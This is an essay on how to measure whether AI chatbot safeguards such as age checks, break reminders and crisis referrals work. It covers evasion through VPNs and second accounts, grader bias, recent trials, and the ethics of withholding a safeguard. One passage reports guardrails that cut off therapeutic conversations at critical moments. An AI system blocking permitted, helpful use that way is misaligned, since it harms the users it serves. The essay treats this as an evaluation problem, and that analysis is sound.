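Blocked users can go elsewhere, and the company's logs won't record it. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) measured this for US state laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking users in nearly all the states that passed such laws. The researchers used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 adult internet users to compare states that Pornhub had already blocked with states that it hadn't.

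Time on Pornhub fell by 54 percent, but time on all adult sites fell by only 8 percent. Of every 100 hours previously spent on the 25 largest sites, about 50 were on sites that ignored the laws. Another 30 continued through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, 10 moved to sites without checks, and 10 stopped. The panel included no minors and couldn't see private browsing, and the laws are not AI safeguards. But a chatbot company that counted only its own refused requests could overestimate its safeguard's effect, just as someone who looked only at Pornhub would overestimate the effect of the laws.

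VPNs would also distort a comparison based on the company's own location data. If a VPN makes a user in a blocked state appear to be in another state, the count is too low in the blocked state and too high in the other. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem because their panel recorded each device's home location.

Second accounts cause a similar problem in a randomised test. Suppose each group contains 100 people who want help with fraud, and each would get it once. The safeguard blocks all 100 in its group, but 40 of them open new accounts that land in the unprotected group and get help there. The logs then contain no cases from the protected group and 140 from the other, a difference of 140, although the safeguard prevented only 60. People who misuse a product also keep looking for ways around its defences, so an effect measured in a two-week test may have disappeared by the third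 month.

The grader can also create an apparent effect. Suppose a safeguard makes replies gentler but no safer, and the grader catches 80 percent of failures written in the old style and 60 percent of those in the new one. If the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000 turns in both groups, the measured rate will be 8 without the safeguard and 6 with it. Using the same grader for both groups doesn't fix this. People who don't know which group a reply came from need to check samples from each, including replies that the grader passed.

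The logs don't record some outcomes. A company may know that someone clicked on a hotline number but not whether they called, or whether the call helped. To find out, it would have to follow up with users who agree to take part or work with researchers who have access to health records.

### Published tests of AI safeguards

Very little of this kind of evidence exists for AI safeguards. No randomised or staggered test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of an AI age check, a break reminder or a crisis referral on users of a live chatbot.

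OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025 and said it would keep adjusting when and how they appear, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). The company may have compared versions internally, but it doesn't seem to have published how the reminders affect users.

**Age checks.** Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations starting on 25 November 2025. Researchers could measure the ban's effect by comparing users just under and just over 18 only if users couldn't choose their side of the cutoff. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) says that users could easily sign up with a false age.

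In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) found no research on whether young people use the crisis services that chatbots recommend. The researchers work for one of these services, Crisis Text Line. They cite a study of adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, in which nobody reported using a crisis line despite the referrals, and some found the referral distressing. Many safety tests nevertheless count a referral as a good response.

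*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a field test of a safeguard. It describes a browser extension that has a second AI model check each ChatGPT or Claude reply and flag problems such as flattery or invented facts. The extension recorded 45 people's conversations for a week without showing warnings, then showed the warnings the next week. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this didn't necessarily change their behaviour discernibly.

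The study had no control group, and Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute changes between the weeks solely to the tool. Participants could also earn up to $40 for giving feedback on the warnings, so they probably paid more attention to them than ordinary users would. A strength of the study was that the model classifying users' reactions wasn't given the week each message came from.

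*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025) reports a randomised trial of the mental health chatbot Woebot, in which 81 people used a version with generative AI and 79 used one with scripted replies. Only the generative version had the new guardrails, so the trial can't separate their effect from that of generative AI. Reviewers found no guardrail failures in 2,207 generated replies. Even if those replies were independent, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 136 per 100,000 replies.

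Larger trials are possible. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people, though it didn't test a safeguard.

### Withholding a safeguard

A controlled test leaves some people without a protection that may work. In the test with 470,000 turns per group, the group on the old system would have about 24 failures that the safeguard would have prevented. This matters little if the failures are wrong film dates, but if they are replies that encourage suicide, a developer with good evidence that the safeguard stops them should release it to everyone and accept weaker evidence about its effect. Barnes and colleagues call randomisation "neither feasible nor appropriate" for Australia's age limit.

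The objection is much weaker when nobody knows whether the safeguard helps. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, cites a case in which guardrails harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, some users felt that age restrictions had taken away something that helped them cope. Releasing a safeguard with uncertain effects to everyone at once is also an experiment on users, but without a comparison group that could reveal harm. The danger of the heart-rhythm drugs became clear only in a trial with a placebo group.

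A mistaken decision can also cause far more failures than the test. If a company handles a billion turns a year and wrongly abandons a safeguard that prevents 5 failures per 100,000 turns, it will have 50,000 extra failures a year, compared with the 24 in the test. This is a good reason to test safeguards whose value is in doubt, though it doesn't justify exposing someone to a known, serious danger.

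Staggered release is often the fairest compromise. Companies commonly release changes gradually to catch bugs, and choosing the order at random needn't make anyone wait longer on average. The developer should decide in advance what result would end the test early, in either direction. Everyone can also keep the protections that already have good evidence behind them. In the Woebot trial, for example, the classifier for statements about self-harm or harming others ran in both groups. A chatbot company could show a hotline number to every user in crisis and randomise only whether the chatbot also offers to connect them.
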